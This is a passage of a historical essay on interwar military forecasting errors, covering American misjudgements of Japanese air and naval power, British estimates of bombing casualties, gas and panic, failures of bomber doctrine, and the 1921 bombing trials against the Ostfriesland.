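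The Japanese navy was using its Zero fighter in combat in China in 1940. That November the US naval attaché forwarded a report from a "reliable" source that the plane had two engines, one pulling and one pushing, and described it as based on a Dutch design. The Zero had one engine and was a Japanese design. Soon afterwards the assistant attaché sat in the cockpit of a Zero at an air show near Tokyo. Pyke dates the show to January 1941, while the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign* (2009) dates it to 1940. The assistant attaché reported the plane's weight, engine power and construction, but some readers accused him of understating its weight and overstating its speed. American engineers could not see why anyone would build such a light fighter.

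American analysts correctly reported that Japanese industry had difficulty making powerful engines, but they did not consider that an engineer might find a way around this weakness. Jiro Horikoshi, who designed the Mitsubishi Zero, saved weight by leaving out armour and self-sealing fuel tanks. This gave the fighter exceptional range and agility, but it also meant that the plane caught fire easily.

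American pilots learned how to fight the Zero within months because those who survived a fight with one had seen how it turned and climbed. Commanders were still misjudging the torpedo more than a year into the war, since the crew of a torpedoed ship could not tell how far the torpedo had travelled.

Pyke argues that such errors mattered less than the accurate American judgement that Japan could not win a long war of attrition. This is convincing for the United States as a whole, because the step-by-step advance gave it time to outproduce Japan. The errors mattered more for the garrison in the Philippines, which could not hold out that long.

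### Prejudice and secrecy

Historians once blamed these failures mainly on racism. David Kahn wrote that racism and rationalism did more than intelligence to shape American views of Japan in 1941, and John Dower called Western assessments prejudice presented as fact. Evidence of prejudice is plentiful. In 1939 the popular writer Fletcher Pratt claimed that Japanese pilots had defective inner ears and poor eyesight. The classified reports on pilots that Pyke studied contain no such biological explanations, but the 1940 handbook attributed the supposed inferiority of Japanese airmen to slow thinking and dependence on routine.

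Pyke considers secrecy the main cause of the errors, and his best evidence is how American estimates of Japanese air power changed over time. They were accurate in the 1920s, when Japan was open, even though prejudice was hardly weaker then. They became poor after 1937, when information grew scarce and officers kept repeating that the Japanese could only copy, which had been a fair description of Japanese aviation in the 1920s.

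But secrecy cannot explain why officers rejected good reports. Prejudice was probably part of the reason, though not always all of it. In April 1940 the naval attaché correctly reported that the *Mogami*-class cruisers had exchanged their 6-inch guns for 8-inch ones. The Bureau of Ordnance replied that the ships could not carry the weight. The mistake was understandable, since *Mogami* had almost broken apart on its trials in 1935, and few people outside Japan knew how thoroughly the Japanese navy had rebuilt the class.

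The historian John Ferris also finds a mixed record in British estimates of Japan. Many assessments of the Japanese army were strikingly accurate, but observers regularly underrated the branches that depended on advanced technology, including the one whose aircraft sank the *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*.

### Counts, quality and intentions

A wrong count is the easiest error to find, because different figures for the same force must be consistent. German factories were making about 700 aircraft a month in 1939. The reserve of nearly 5,000 implied by the Air Staff's error would have taken their entire output for about seven months, leaving none for the squadrons. The Air Staff could have tried this comparison, because Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre studied these factories.

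Estimates of a rival's fleet could include ships that did not exist. British and American officers collected "reliable" reports that Japan was building very large cruisers with 11-inch guns, and one informant supplied a sketch. Pyke says the US Navy ordered six *Alaska*-class ships in response, though the reports he cites date from 1941 and the order from 1940, so earlier rumours must have prompted it. Japan was not building any such cruisers, but its naval staff ordered six in reply to the American ones. Japan really was building giant battleships, and there was physical evidence of them. In January 1939 a British assistant attaché judged the length of one hull from the welding lights behind its screens, and noted that the shipyard had strengthened its slipway. It would have been worth asking for similar evidence of the cruisers before ordering ships to fight them.

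To judge the quality of a rival's weapon, officers needed technical knowledge and preferably the weapon itself. The US Army never sent an air specialist to Tokyo and left infantry and artillery officers to assess Japanese aircraft. After the Chinese shot down and tested a new Japanese naval fighter in February 1938, an American report correctly concluded that Japan could now design and build aircraft without foreign help, but other officers ignored it. In the torpedo case, the Bureau of Ordnance could have experimented with oxygen before ruling it out. The bureau was also a poor choice to assess the torpedo report, which implied that the bureau's own torpedoes were inferior.

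Intentions were the hardest to estimate, but observers could compare what a government said with what it was buying. German aircraft orders in 1934 were a better guide than Hitler's assurances about parity. The British could also have asked whether German bombers had the bases and fighter escorts for a knock-out blow. The Luftwaffe opened its attack on Poland by striking the Polish air force, and within a fortnight the Air Staff had decided that aircraft factories were a very probable first target in Britain.

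Attachés sometimes could not discover a rival's intentions because the rival had not yet formed them. American attachés never learned how Japan would use its aircraft carriers in battle, but Japanese officers did not decide this themselves until months before Pearl Harbor.

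## Forecasting what bombers and gas would do

To work out how many beds to prepare, hospital planners needed a count of German bombers and an estimate of how many people each ton of bombs would kill or injure, a figure called casualties per ton. British officials based their figure on a few raids on London at the end of the First World War and were still using it in 1939.

German bombers raided Britain 52 times from May 1917 and killed 836 people, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). The worst raid, on London on 13 June 1917, killed 162 and injured 432. A graph in Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008) shows that the attacks of 1914–18 never killed or seriously wounded more than about 600 people in a month.

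### Fifty casualties per ton

Richard Titmuss's *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), the official history of British wartime social policy, reconstructs the Air Staff's estimate of casualties from bombing. Its first chapter, *The Expected Attack*, reports that about 300 tons of bombs caused 4,820 casualties across the country in the First World War, or 16 per ton. The rate was 52 per ton for sixteen night raids on London and 121 for two daytime raids there. In 1924 the Air Staff rounded the night figure to 50, applied it to densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

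Titmuss lists the weaknesses of this casualty rate in his second chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The Air Staff calculated it by dividing 1,088 killed and injured by an estimated 21 tons of bombs. Two of the sixteen raids caused over 40 per cent of the casualties, and one disaster at a printing works accounted for 123. British anti-aircraft shells caused another 130, and a rush to a shelter caused 28. The official air history later put the bombs at about 24.5 tons. Using that tonnage and excluding casualties from the shells and the rush lowers the rate to 38 casualties per ton.

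Treating the rate as constant was a worse mistake. People who have died, gone to hospital or left the city cannot become casualties the next day, so the rate should fall as an attack continues. The experts who made the estimates knew how speculative they were. But the Ministry of Health had no way to dispute them, and by 1937 most senior civil officials did not know where the number had come from.

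### From tons to a total

The expected weight of attack kept growing. In 1922 the Committee of Imperial Defence spoke of 75 tons of bombs a day on London. By 1934 the Air Staff's maximum was 150 tons a day, and in 1937 it forecast 644. It reached this figure by assuming that Germany would have 1,710 bombers in April 1939, able to drop a total of 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, and then more for British defences, bad weather and accidents. It also allowed for an attack of 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

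In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed, for a study of compensation, that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. That total implies about 600 tons a day:

600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties

The forecast was 30,000 casualties a day. The Ministry of Health used such figures to work out that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, so it considered mass burials in lime.

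In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department raised the multiplier to 72 casualties per ton of bombs, after reports that 42 tons had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. About six months after the change, the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole war in Barcelona, where 730 tons of bombs had caused only 17.2 casualties per ton. This was very close to the rate British cities later experienced. Titmuss could not establish whether all the officials who needed these figures saw them.

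### What the bombs did

The table sets the forecasts beside the results, mostly from Titmuss's later chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | Pre-war forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
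| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in the first year | About 222,000 in the whole war |
| People made homeless | No clear forecast | About 2,250,000 by June 1941 |

Germany dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom during the war. At the forecast rate of 50 casualties per ton, they would have killed or injured 3.55 million people, but they killed or injured 295,000, about a twelfth as many. The rate in large cities was about a third of the forecast, and the national rate was only about four per ton because many bombs fell where few people lived. Within the London region in early 1941, the rate ranged from 2.9 per ton in the least populated districts to about 20 in the most crowded.

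By December 1941 Germany had dropped about 57,000 tons of bombs, well over the 36,000 implied by the sixty-day forecast. But the heavy raids began a year later than planners had feared and were spread over many months, which gave people time to move, repair their houses and get used to the danger.

The lower rate in the cities is harder to explain. Mistakes in the 1917–18 figures account for some of it. Shelters and evacuation account for more, though their effect had limits. *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss's chapter on morale, reports that in November 1940 six in ten Londoners were sleeping at home and not in a shelter. In several South London boroughs that December, investigators found that only about half the people with a shelter nearby were using it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that full use would have halved deaths and serious injuries among people exposed to medium-sized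 bombs. The German move to night bombing explains less of the gap than it might seem to, since the Air Staff had based its figure on night raids. Titmuss concludes that technical reasons cannot account for the whole gap, and also blames uncritical use of old evidence and a lack of research on high explosive.

The planners underestimated the damage to houses. Each ton of bombs that fell on a built-up area destroyed about ten houses and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable. For every civilian killed, 35 lost their homes. In September 1939 many of the schemes to feed and shelter homeless people were still only plans, and most places had made little progress a year later.

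### Mass panic

The first committee on air raid precautions reported in 1924 that the moral effect of bombing would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical. Its main evidence was that Londoners had crowded into underground stations in 1917–18, as many as 300,000 on one night. The Psychologist notes that the Committee of Imperial Defence interpreted this as a lack of resolve. Going underground was also sensible in a city with hardly any shelters.

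Throughout the 1930s, officials planned for panic. In 1931 an evacuation committee suggested a police cordon around London to stop people fleeing in disorder. From late 1937 the Commissioner of Police was asking for about 17,000 regular troops to control crowds leaving the city.

In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Applied to the official casualty estimates, this ratio implied 3 to 4 million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neuroses in six months. The result therefore contained every error in the tonnage and the multiplier, and the psychiatrists' ratio added another. They had no experience of bombed civilians and reasoned largely from soldiers who had broken down in the First World War. They expected civilians, who lacked a soldier's training and discipline, to do worse.

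When the raids came, fewer patients attended hospitals and clinics with neurotic illness, suicides fell, and drunkenness dropped by more than half. Workers whose homes became permanently uninhabitable missed about six days of work on average. Reviewing Titmuss's book, The Spectator (1950) reported that psychiatrists had found their consulting rooms deserted. Clinic attendance is a poor measure of fear, and Titmuss has no doubt that many people were very frightened. But if millions had been unable to function, it would have shown up in these figures.

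Some good evidence was again available before the war. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the Spanish Civil War had brought no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses, and that hysteria was very rare.

Titmuss thinks that morale held partly because people could escape if the strain became too much. Many stayed because they knew they could send their children away, go to a shelter or walk out of the city for the night. About 500,000 fewer people left Greater London during the nine months of bombing than in the weeks around the outbreak of war. He reasonably cautions that an attack as sudden and heavy as the one officials feared might not have proved them so clearly wrong. Londoners never faced the feared 700 tons of bombs a day, so nobody knows how they would have behaved.

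### Gas

In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department assumed that a quarter of the bomb load would be gas, while admitting that its use was doubtful. Officials prepared for gas earlier and more thoroughly than for explosives. Five of the eight handbooks the department issued in 1935–36 dealt with gas, and by the end of 1937 manufacturers had made 19.5 million filter containers for masks. During the Munich crisis of September 1938 local authorities handed out about 38 million masks.

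One reason was that government chemists had studied gas for years, whereas ministers had been unwilling to pay for research on high explosive. Another was that householders could take precautions against gas. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who recalls in *ARP* (Haldane, 1938) that he helped his father design some of the first gas masks, considered a mask almost complete protection. In a passage quoted in Time's *Last Trumpet*, he wrote that it would keep its wearer safe in a concentration of phosgene that would probably kill an unprotected man in one breath.

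Germany never dropped gas on British cities, and historians have offered several explanations:

- **Retaliation.** Both sides had gas and could reach each other's cities. In 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to use it on Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union.
- **Protection.** Masks made gas less effective than the same weight of explosive or incendiary bombs.
- **Military inconvenience.** Gas slowed an advancing army, and German forces relied heavily on horses, which were hard to protect.
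- **Bad intelligence.** German chemists had discovered nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had them too.
- **Law and sentiment.** The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas, and Hitler had himself been gassed in 1918.

The last explanation is the weakest, given how readily Hitler's government broke treaties and murdered people with gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who had few masks and could not retaliate in kind. These cases therefore don't show whether fear of retaliation or the protection of masks mattered more. Fear of retaliation seems to have mattered more, because a mask does not stop mustard gas from burning the skin, and because the same fear restrained Britain. In July 1944 Churchill asked his Chiefs of Staff to consider gas attacks on Germany,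 and they advised against it partly because Germany would retaliate.

The gas forecast is the hardest to judge because it is unclear why Germany did not use gas against Britain. Masks were useful, though never needed, if they helped persuade Germany that a gas attack would achieve little. But if fear of retaliation was enough to deter Germany, Britain could have put some of that effort into studying what high explosive does to a street of houses.

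### What the forecasts caused

Churchill believed the forecasts had helped cause the surrender at Munich. In October 1941 he complained to Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, that pre-war pictures of air destruction had depressed the statesmen of the time and "played a definite part in the desertion of Czechoslovakia". *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the official history of British bombing, prints his minute in full. As proof of the exaggeration, he wrote that Britain had provided 750,000 beds for air raid casualties and never needed more than 6,000. In his memoirs he changed the first number to 250,000.

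The Air Staff admitted that its estimates had been largely "crystal gazing", but blamed the Munich agreement on bankers and economists who feared the cost of rearmament. Neither side was impartial. Churchill had himself spread alarm, telling the Commons in 1934 that bombing would drive 3 or 4 million people out of London.

Evacuation had mixed results. The Spectator says only 45 per cent of the expected number of people left under the official scheme in the first evacuation, and many soon went home. But the scheme stayed open and voluntary through the raids and reduced the number of people exposed to the bombing.

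The best result of the fear of bombing was Britain's air defence system. At the end of 1934 the Air Ministry formed a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard to look for new ways to stop bombers. Within weeks the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt proposed detecting them by reflected radio waves, and on 26 February 1935 his equipment picked up a bomber about eight miles away near Daventry. In 1936, well before it had a full chain of radar stations, the RAF began exercises at Biggin Hill to learn how to guide fighters to an approaching formation.

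By 1940, coastal radar stations located aircraft by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. Their operators telephoned each aircraft's position to a filter room at Fighter Command headquarters, where staff combined reports from several stations into one track. Once the raiders had crossed the coast, volunteers of the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear. Controllers in each sector then told the fighter pilots by radio where to fly. Because of this warning, squadrons could wait on the ground instead of using up fuel and pilots on patrol.

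Fear of a knock-out blow also helped secure funding for fighters. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defence, argued that the RAF's first task was to prevent such a blow, and that it did not need as many bombers as Germany to do so. The Cabinet accepted this over the Air Staff's objections.

Good preparation probably did not require an exaggerated forecast. At 15 casualties per ton instead of 50, the Air Staff's 644 tons a day would still have killed or injured about 580,000 people in sixty days, enough to justify radar. Radar, shelters and evacuation were also useful against an attack of almost any size. Providing the right number of beds and coffins, however, depended on an accurate casualty estimate, and planners had no estimate of how many people would be made homeless.

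Britain's air defences worked much better by day than by night. In his official despatch, *Air Operations by Fighter Command*, its former commander Douglas (1948) calls the night bomber the most urgent problem facing the air defences at the beginning of November 1940. Stanley Baldwin had told the Commons in 1932 that the bomber would always get through, and on most nights in the winter of 1940–41 it did. Predictions of what would happen after the bombers got through were less accurate.

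### The bomber forces' own theory

British and American airmen applied the same beliefs to their own bombers. The RAF had built its doctrine around attack since the 1920s. Its planners assumed that bombers could find targets in Germany and defend themselves with their guns. The Air Ministry had held since 1923 that effective long-range escort fighters were impossible. Instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School taught that bombers flying high in close formation could protect one another and destroy chosen factories in daylight.

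The British theory failed first. On 18 December 1939 German fighters, warned by radar, intercepted 22 unescorted Wellington bombers off Wilhelmshaven, and twelve of the bombers were lost. Bomber Command switched to night bombing, which made its aircraft harder for fighters to find but also made it harder for crews to find their targets.

In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a member of the War Cabinet secretariat, measured how accurately British bombers were finding their targets at night. He examined over 600 photographs taken by bombers on night raids in June and July. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets, he found that only one in three had come within five miles. Over the French ports it was two in three, but over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, it was one in ten. As a share of all aircraft sent out, the proportions were a third lower. A circle with a five-mile radius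 covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the crews who came within five miles had probably still hit open country.

Bomber Command disputed Butt's findings. Its senior staff officer, Robert Saundby, said that the weather had been unusually bad and that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who later led the command, thought the commanders gave them to their best crews. Later raids supported Butt's findings. On 1 October 1941, crews sent to Karlsruhe and Stuttgart flew over 27 other places, from Aachen to Chemnitz. In April 1942, according to the Government of Canada's *Crucible of War*, bombing photographs still rarely showed the target.

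The Air Staff responded that if crews could not hit factories, they could attack whole towns. Its planners based their calculations on the German raid on Coventry in November 1940, which had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants and reduced the city's activity by 63 per cent. They assumed that six such raids would put a town beyond recovery, and calculated that doing this to 43 German towns with 15 million people would take 4,000 bombers. Portal told Churchill that this force could break Germany in six months. As with the 1924 figure of 50 casualties per ton, the planners had treated the results of one exceptional attack as a constant rate. The plan also depended on Germans giving way under bombing that the British had withstood, and Portal wrote that informed opinion considered German morale much more vulnerable.

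Churchill replied that the effects of bombing had proved greatly exaggerated, and warned against using arithmetic to express confidence in it. He kept building the bomber force anyway because he had few other ways to attack Germany. Webster and Frankland judge that the British and American bomber forces together eventually became decisively important in Germany's defeat. By then the British force had new navigation aids, marker aircraft and many more heavy bombers, none of which had been requirements in the pre-war theory.

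The Americans kept bombing by day. On 17 August 1943 the US Eighth Air Force sent 376 bombers to Schweinfurt, where much of Germany's ball-bearing industry was, and to Regensburg, and lost 60. On 14 October it sent 291 to Schweinfurt and lost another 60. At that rate only about three crews in ten would have survived five raids. The Eighth Air Force then stopped sending bombers deep into Germany until it had enough long-range fighters to escort them, early in 1944.

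### Why peacetime trials had not exposed the error

Peacetime trials had been too easy to show how bombers would perform in war. In 1938 RAF bomber crews did only about 9 per cent of their flying at night, and little of that in real darkness, with towns still lit. Bomber and fighter squadrons practised against each other only in occasional large exercises, and gunners learned their work on short visits to training camps. American crews practised in clear weather on marked, undefended targets. When the Air Corps was forming its doctrine, its new bombers were also about as fast as its fighters, which made interception look unlikely.

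But the British had plenty of warning about their navigation and gunnery. Over two years, Bomber Command had 478 forced landings because pilots got lost. In May 1939 one group commander reported that crews flying above cloud by day could expect to come within about fifty miles of their target. In July Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, the head of Bomber Command, wrote that his gunners had no real confidence in their ability to use their equipment in war. The Air Ministry knew this and had begun to improve training, but it did not revise the plans that depended on accurate navigation and effective gunnery.

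Scientific help went mainly to air defence. From 1937 Tizard also chaired a committee on air offence, which discussed guiding bombers by radio at its fourth meeting. It had no direct link with Bomber Command like the one his defence committee had with Fighter Command, and no bomber unit carried out experiments for it. In November 1938 he complained that nobody seemed very anxious to have its advice. When radar for bombers came up again in July 1939, Watson-Watt said that faster research would delay other vital work.

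Radar should also have raised doubts about unescorted bombing. By 1939 senior British airmen knew that radar could detect a bomber formation in time for fighters to meet it. They had good reason to ask whether Germany could do the same, and Germany had its own radar by then.

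## Judging a staged test: the 1921 bombing of warships

The best-known peacetime trial of bombers took place off Virginia in June and July 1921. Army and Navy aircraft sank four former German warships, including the battleship *Ostfriesland*, and the two services argued for years about what this proved.

They were also arguing about money and organisation. The Army had long defended the coast out to the range of its guns and left everything beyond to the Navy. Aircraft could attack an enemy fleet far from shore, so Army airmen wanted to take over that mission, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Battleship Trials*. Brigadier General Billy Mitchell, the assistant chief of the Army Air Service, also wanted to merge Army and Navy aviation into one independent service like the RAF. The Navy was determined to keep its own aircraft.

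In the autumn of 1920 the Navy ran its own trial on the old battleship *Indiana*. Airmen dropped dummy bombs to see where they fell, and the Navy then set off explosives on and around the ship. Captain William Leahy, who directed gunnery, concluded that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or put it completely out of action. Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008), which takes Mitchell's side, says the Navy limited the explosions by assuming that 11 per cent of bombs would hit, when other evidence suggested about 40 per cent. Photographs of the damage reached the newspapers that December, and the Navy agreed to a joint trial after members of Congress began pressing for one.

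### The targets and the rules

The United States had received several German warships after the war on condition that it destroyed or demilitarised them by 9 August 1921. The Navy offered a submarine, a destroyer, a cruiser and the *Ostfriesland* as bombing targets. It added the old American battleship *Iowa*, which it could steer by radio, for an exercise with dummy bombs.

Officers of both services met in May to settle the details. The minutes, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921), show that the services wanted different experiments. Captain Kurtz said the Navy mainly wanted to learn the effect of explosives, rather than try out tactics. Aircraft would therefore begin with small bombs and work up to large ones, while a board of officers inspected the cruiser and the battleship after each attack. Mitchell wanted to attack without pausing. He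 also asked for torpedoes, which the Navy's orders ruled out.

The Army could score two hits on the battleship with its heaviest bomb. Mitchell asked whether a bomb that exploded in the water beside a ship would count as a hit, and Kurtz answered that the board would decide.

Mitchell proposed a site off Cape Hatteras, 30 miles from land, but the Navy chose one about twice as far out. Air Force Magazine presents the distance as one of several attempts to make him fail. The reason recorded in the minutes is that his site would have needed a temporary air base. Mitchell ended the meetings by saying that everything was satisfactory, although he disliked starting the trial without ever having bombed a ship.

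### The attacks

Captain Alfred Johnson of the Navy directed the air operations. *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921) gives the number of bombs and hits for each ship.

| Date | Target | Bombs dropped | Direct hits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Submarine *U-117* | 12 | 2 | Sank in 12 minutes |
| 29 June | Battleship *Iowa*, moving | 80 dummies | 2 | Accuracy test only |
| 13 July | Destroyer *G-102* | 88 | 24 | Sank |
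| 18 July | Cruiser *Frankfurt* | 74 | 12 | Sank |
| 20–21 July | Battleship *Ostfriesland* | 64 | 16 | Sank on the second day |

The *Iowa* exercise most closely resembled war. The aircraft had to find the ship somewhere between 50 and 100 miles offshore and bomb it from 4,000 feet as it zigzagged. Mitchell kept his bombers out because he thought an attack without live bombs was meaningless. Naval Gazing (2019) reports that the *Iowa* was making only six knots and that most of the misses fell around its bow, which suggests the crews had overestimated its speed. Johnson calculated that 15 of the 80 bombs would have hit a ship the size of the *Ostfriesland*.

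On 20 July aircraft dropped 52 bombs of up to 600 pounds at the *Ostfriesland*, and 13 hit. The hits did little damage, but bombs that fell close alongside opened leaks, and by morning the stern was three feet lower in the water. Five 1,000-pound bombs followed. Three hit without doing vital damage, and no bomb in the trial pierced an armoured deck.

Around midday seven Army aircraft arrived with 2,000-pound bombs, which their crews aimed at the water beside the *Ostfriesland*. Johnson explains that an explosion on an open deck loses most of its force to the air, whereas one under water, close to the hull, is extremely destructive. He recalls much later that he and Mitchell had already discussed this, because a 100-pound bomb falling near a minesweeper had damaged machinery inside it (Johnson, in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*). The *Ostfriesland* turned over and sank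 22 minutes after the first 2,000-pound bomb.

According to Air Force Magazine, Johnson had told the Army that morning to bring no more than three 2,000-pound bombs. Mitchell replied that his aircraft would continue until they had made their two direct hits, and sent them all. His crews were trying to miss, so this condition set no limit on the bombing. The Navy therefore lost the chance to find out what a 2,000-pound bomb would do to a battleship's deck, communications or crew. The guide to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Papers of Vice Admiral Alfred W. Johnson* lists a report by Johnson on the Army aircraft's disregard of orders.

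### What each side concluded

Mitchell reported that none of the ships would have stayed serviceable for ten minutes if the Army had been free to attack as it wished. Naval officers in The Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921) thought the *Ostfriesland* would have come through practically undamaged under war conditions, with modern protection and tactics. General Menoher, Mitchell's superior, had asked for Mitchell's dismissal a week before the trials began, yet he told the same newspaper that the real lesson was that a bomb could sink a battleship.

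On 19 August the Joint Board published its conclusions, signed by General John Pershing, the Army's new chief of staff. It held that aircraft had added to the dangers facing battleships but had not made them obsolete, and that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet. It also called the development of the air services essential, according to a cable in the New Zealand Times' *Battleship Supreme* (1921). The Navy Department later reissued the document as the Army and Navy Joint Board's *Report of Joint Board on results of aviation and ordnance tests* (1926).

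Critics of the trial had good grounds for saying that it favoured the bombers:

- The *Ostfriesland* was at anchor. A bomb takes about eleven seconds to fall 2,000 feet, and in that time a ship at 21 knots moves nearly 400 feet.
- No crew was aboard to pump out water or stop leaks, so the ship flooded overnight between the attacks.
- No guns or fighters opposed the bombers, which could fly as low as 1,200 feet.
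- Destroyers stationed every seven miles marked the way from the airfield.
- The Navy postponed attacks when fog, wind or sea made flying difficult.

Other conditions made the bombers' task harder. They had no torpedoes, had to begin with bombs too small for the job, and lost time circling while inspectors were aboard. The empty ships also carried no ammunition for the bombs to set off. The board of officers that watched the trials listed the conditions that had helped the airmen but still called the airplane a powerful weapon of offence, because live bombs alone had sunk every ship they were used against.

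Johnson's assessment in October 1921 was more precise than Mitchell's or the Joint Board's. He thought land-based bombers could sink ships 100 to 200 miles offshore. Farther out, he wrote, bombers would not be a serious threat until heavy ones could fly from carriers, which the Navy did not yet have. He also thought ships with their own light fighters would be safe, because fighters could easily beat slow bombers. Readers could watch for these specific conditions, whereas the Joint Board did not say what would have to change before the battleship lost its place.

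According to *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, Congress passed the act creating the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics on 12 July, nine days before the *Ostfriesland* sank. Air Force Magazine lists the new bureau among the benefits naval airmen drew from Mitchell's success. His campaign may have helped create it, but the sinking came too late to do so.

### The unfinished battleship *Washington*

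The Washington Treaty required the United States to dispose of the *Washington*, a modern battleship still under construction. In November 1924 the Navy used the hull to find out whether explosions alongside would sink a newer ship, as they had sunk the *Ostfriesland*. The Navy set off underwater charges against the hull, representing three of the largest bombs and two of the largest torpedoes. The inner hull held, the ship never leaned more than five degrees, and candles on the deck stayed alight. The ship was still afloat four days later, after a gale, and the Navy finally sank it with 14 hits from 14-inch guns.

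The General Board used these results in a report to the President in February 1925, which Time's *Direct Hits* summarises. The Board argued that bombers were not a serious threat to battleships. Explosions alongside would not greatly endanger a modern hull. Direct hits would have to come from a great height, because a bomber flying low would face anti-aircraft fire and its bombs would be too slow to pierce the deck. A bomb dropped from 12,000 feet takes 28 seconds to fall, and a ship at 21 knots covers almost 1,000 feet in that time. The British had dropped 114 bombs on their radio-controlled battleship *Agamemnon* from between 5,000 and 12,000 feet without a hit. The Board concluded that the battleship was "the element of ultimate force in the fleet".

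This was a good argument against bombers flying level at high altitude, but the *Washington* test gave little support to a wider conclusion. Only two aircraft took part. After several practice runs, each dropped one armour-piercing shell without explosive from 4,000 feet. One shell hit but did not pierce the deck. In testimony reported in *Aircraft in War*, an admiral agreed that aircraft had not had a real chance to show what they could do. The Board also relied on trials in which gunners hit a cloth sleeve towed at 4,500 feet three times in four attempts. But Johnson later recalled other pre-war tests in which anti-aircraft guns could not reliably bring down high-flying aircraft.

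### The evidence of the war

When Japanese aircraft attacked the *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya, both ships were under way, fully manned and firing back, and the *Prince of Wales* had entered service that year. High-level bombers hit each ship once, but torpedoes sank them. An early torpedo hit damaged one of the *Prince of Wales*'s propeller shafts, and the turning shaft let water deep into the hull. The ship then lost much of the electric power that worked its pumps and guns. The *Washington*, an unfinished hull with no engines running, could not have failed this way.

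Johnson's claim about fighters held up, because neither British ship had fighters overhead. His 200-mile limit proved too low, since the Japanese had flown more than 400 miles from their bases.

High-level bombing of moving ships was as ineffective as the General Board had expected. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the Army's B-17s damaged no major Japanese ships, while the Navy's dive bombers were decisive. A dive bomber flies straight at the ship and releases its bomb low, so the ship has only a few seconds to turn away. A history of Mitchell's feud with the Navy argues that the Army's faith in high-level attacks on ships went back to his campaign for the coastal defence mission, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2014) endorses that argument. Johnson reports at second hand that high-flying Japanese aircraft never hit an American warship under way.

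Level bombers did much better against stationary ships. At Pearl Harbor, a bomb dropped from about 10,000 feet blew up the moored battleship *Arizona*, and in November 1944 British heavy bombers sank the German battleship *Tirpitz* at anchor in Norway. The main exception among moving ships was the Italian battleship *Roma*, which German aircraft sank from high altitude in September 1943 with radio-guided bombs.

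| Claim | Who made it | Wartime result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft can sink any battleship | Mitchell | Right, most often with torpedoes when the ship was moving |
| A modern battleship would survive such an attack practically uninjured | Naval officers, 1921 | Wrong |
| High-level bombers will rarely hit a moving ship | General Board | Right, until guided bombs |
| Aircraft will make navies obsolete | Mitchell, according to Johnson | Wrong: aircraft crossed the Pacific with the fleet |
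| The battleship is the final arbiter at sea | General Board | Wrong by 1942 |

Battleships remained useful after they were no longer the most important warships. In *Today's Battleship*, Rear Admiral Blandy, the head of the Navy's ordnance bureau, said that carriers depended on battleships' anti-aircraft fire. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Battleship Paid Dividends* (1946) considers their work with landing forces far more important than guarding convoys. In 1925 the General Board had defended battleships for a role other than protecting carriers or working with landing forces.

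### A trial that could have settled the dispute

The 1921 trials could show how bombs of different sizes damaged a hull and whether bombs alone could sink a battleship. But the services and Congress were arguing about whether aircraft could find and sink a defended fleet at sea often enough to justify buying fewer battleships. To settle this, they needed to know how many aircraft would get past the defenses, how often each would hit, and how many hits it would take to sink a ship.

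One in four bombs hit the ship directly in the *Ostfriesland* attack, compared with one in forty in the *Iowa* exercise. If four hits were enough to disable a battleship, an attacker would need 16 bombs at the first rate and 160 at the second, even without losing any aircraft to guns or fighters. The *Iowa* exercise was more relevant to the dispute, though the public remembered the sinking of the *Ostfriesland*.

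A better trial would have used a radio-controlled ship turning at full speed. Aircraft would have attacked it with dummy bombs and torpedoes, from several heights and in dives, while fighters tried to intercept them and umpires counted the losses. Live explosives used against a complete modern ship with its engines running would have shown how many hits were enough. Part of this was possible in 1921. Soon after the trials, a naval squadron used practice torpedoes to attack four battleships steaming at 17 knots and, in Johnson's words, "made a fine score". That exercise resembled the attack on the *Prince of Wales* more closely than anything done to the *Ostfriesland*.

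An essay in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Future Naval War* (1940) called it negligence to base plans on expert opinion alone when there were practical ways to get the facts. But even a perfect trial in 1921 would have tested only the aircraft of that year. Some flew at barely 70 miles an hour, and none could carry a heavy bomb from a ship. The Navy would have had to repeat the trial every few years to find out when newer aircraft changed the result.

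## Testing ideas in war games and fleet exercises: the aircraft carrier

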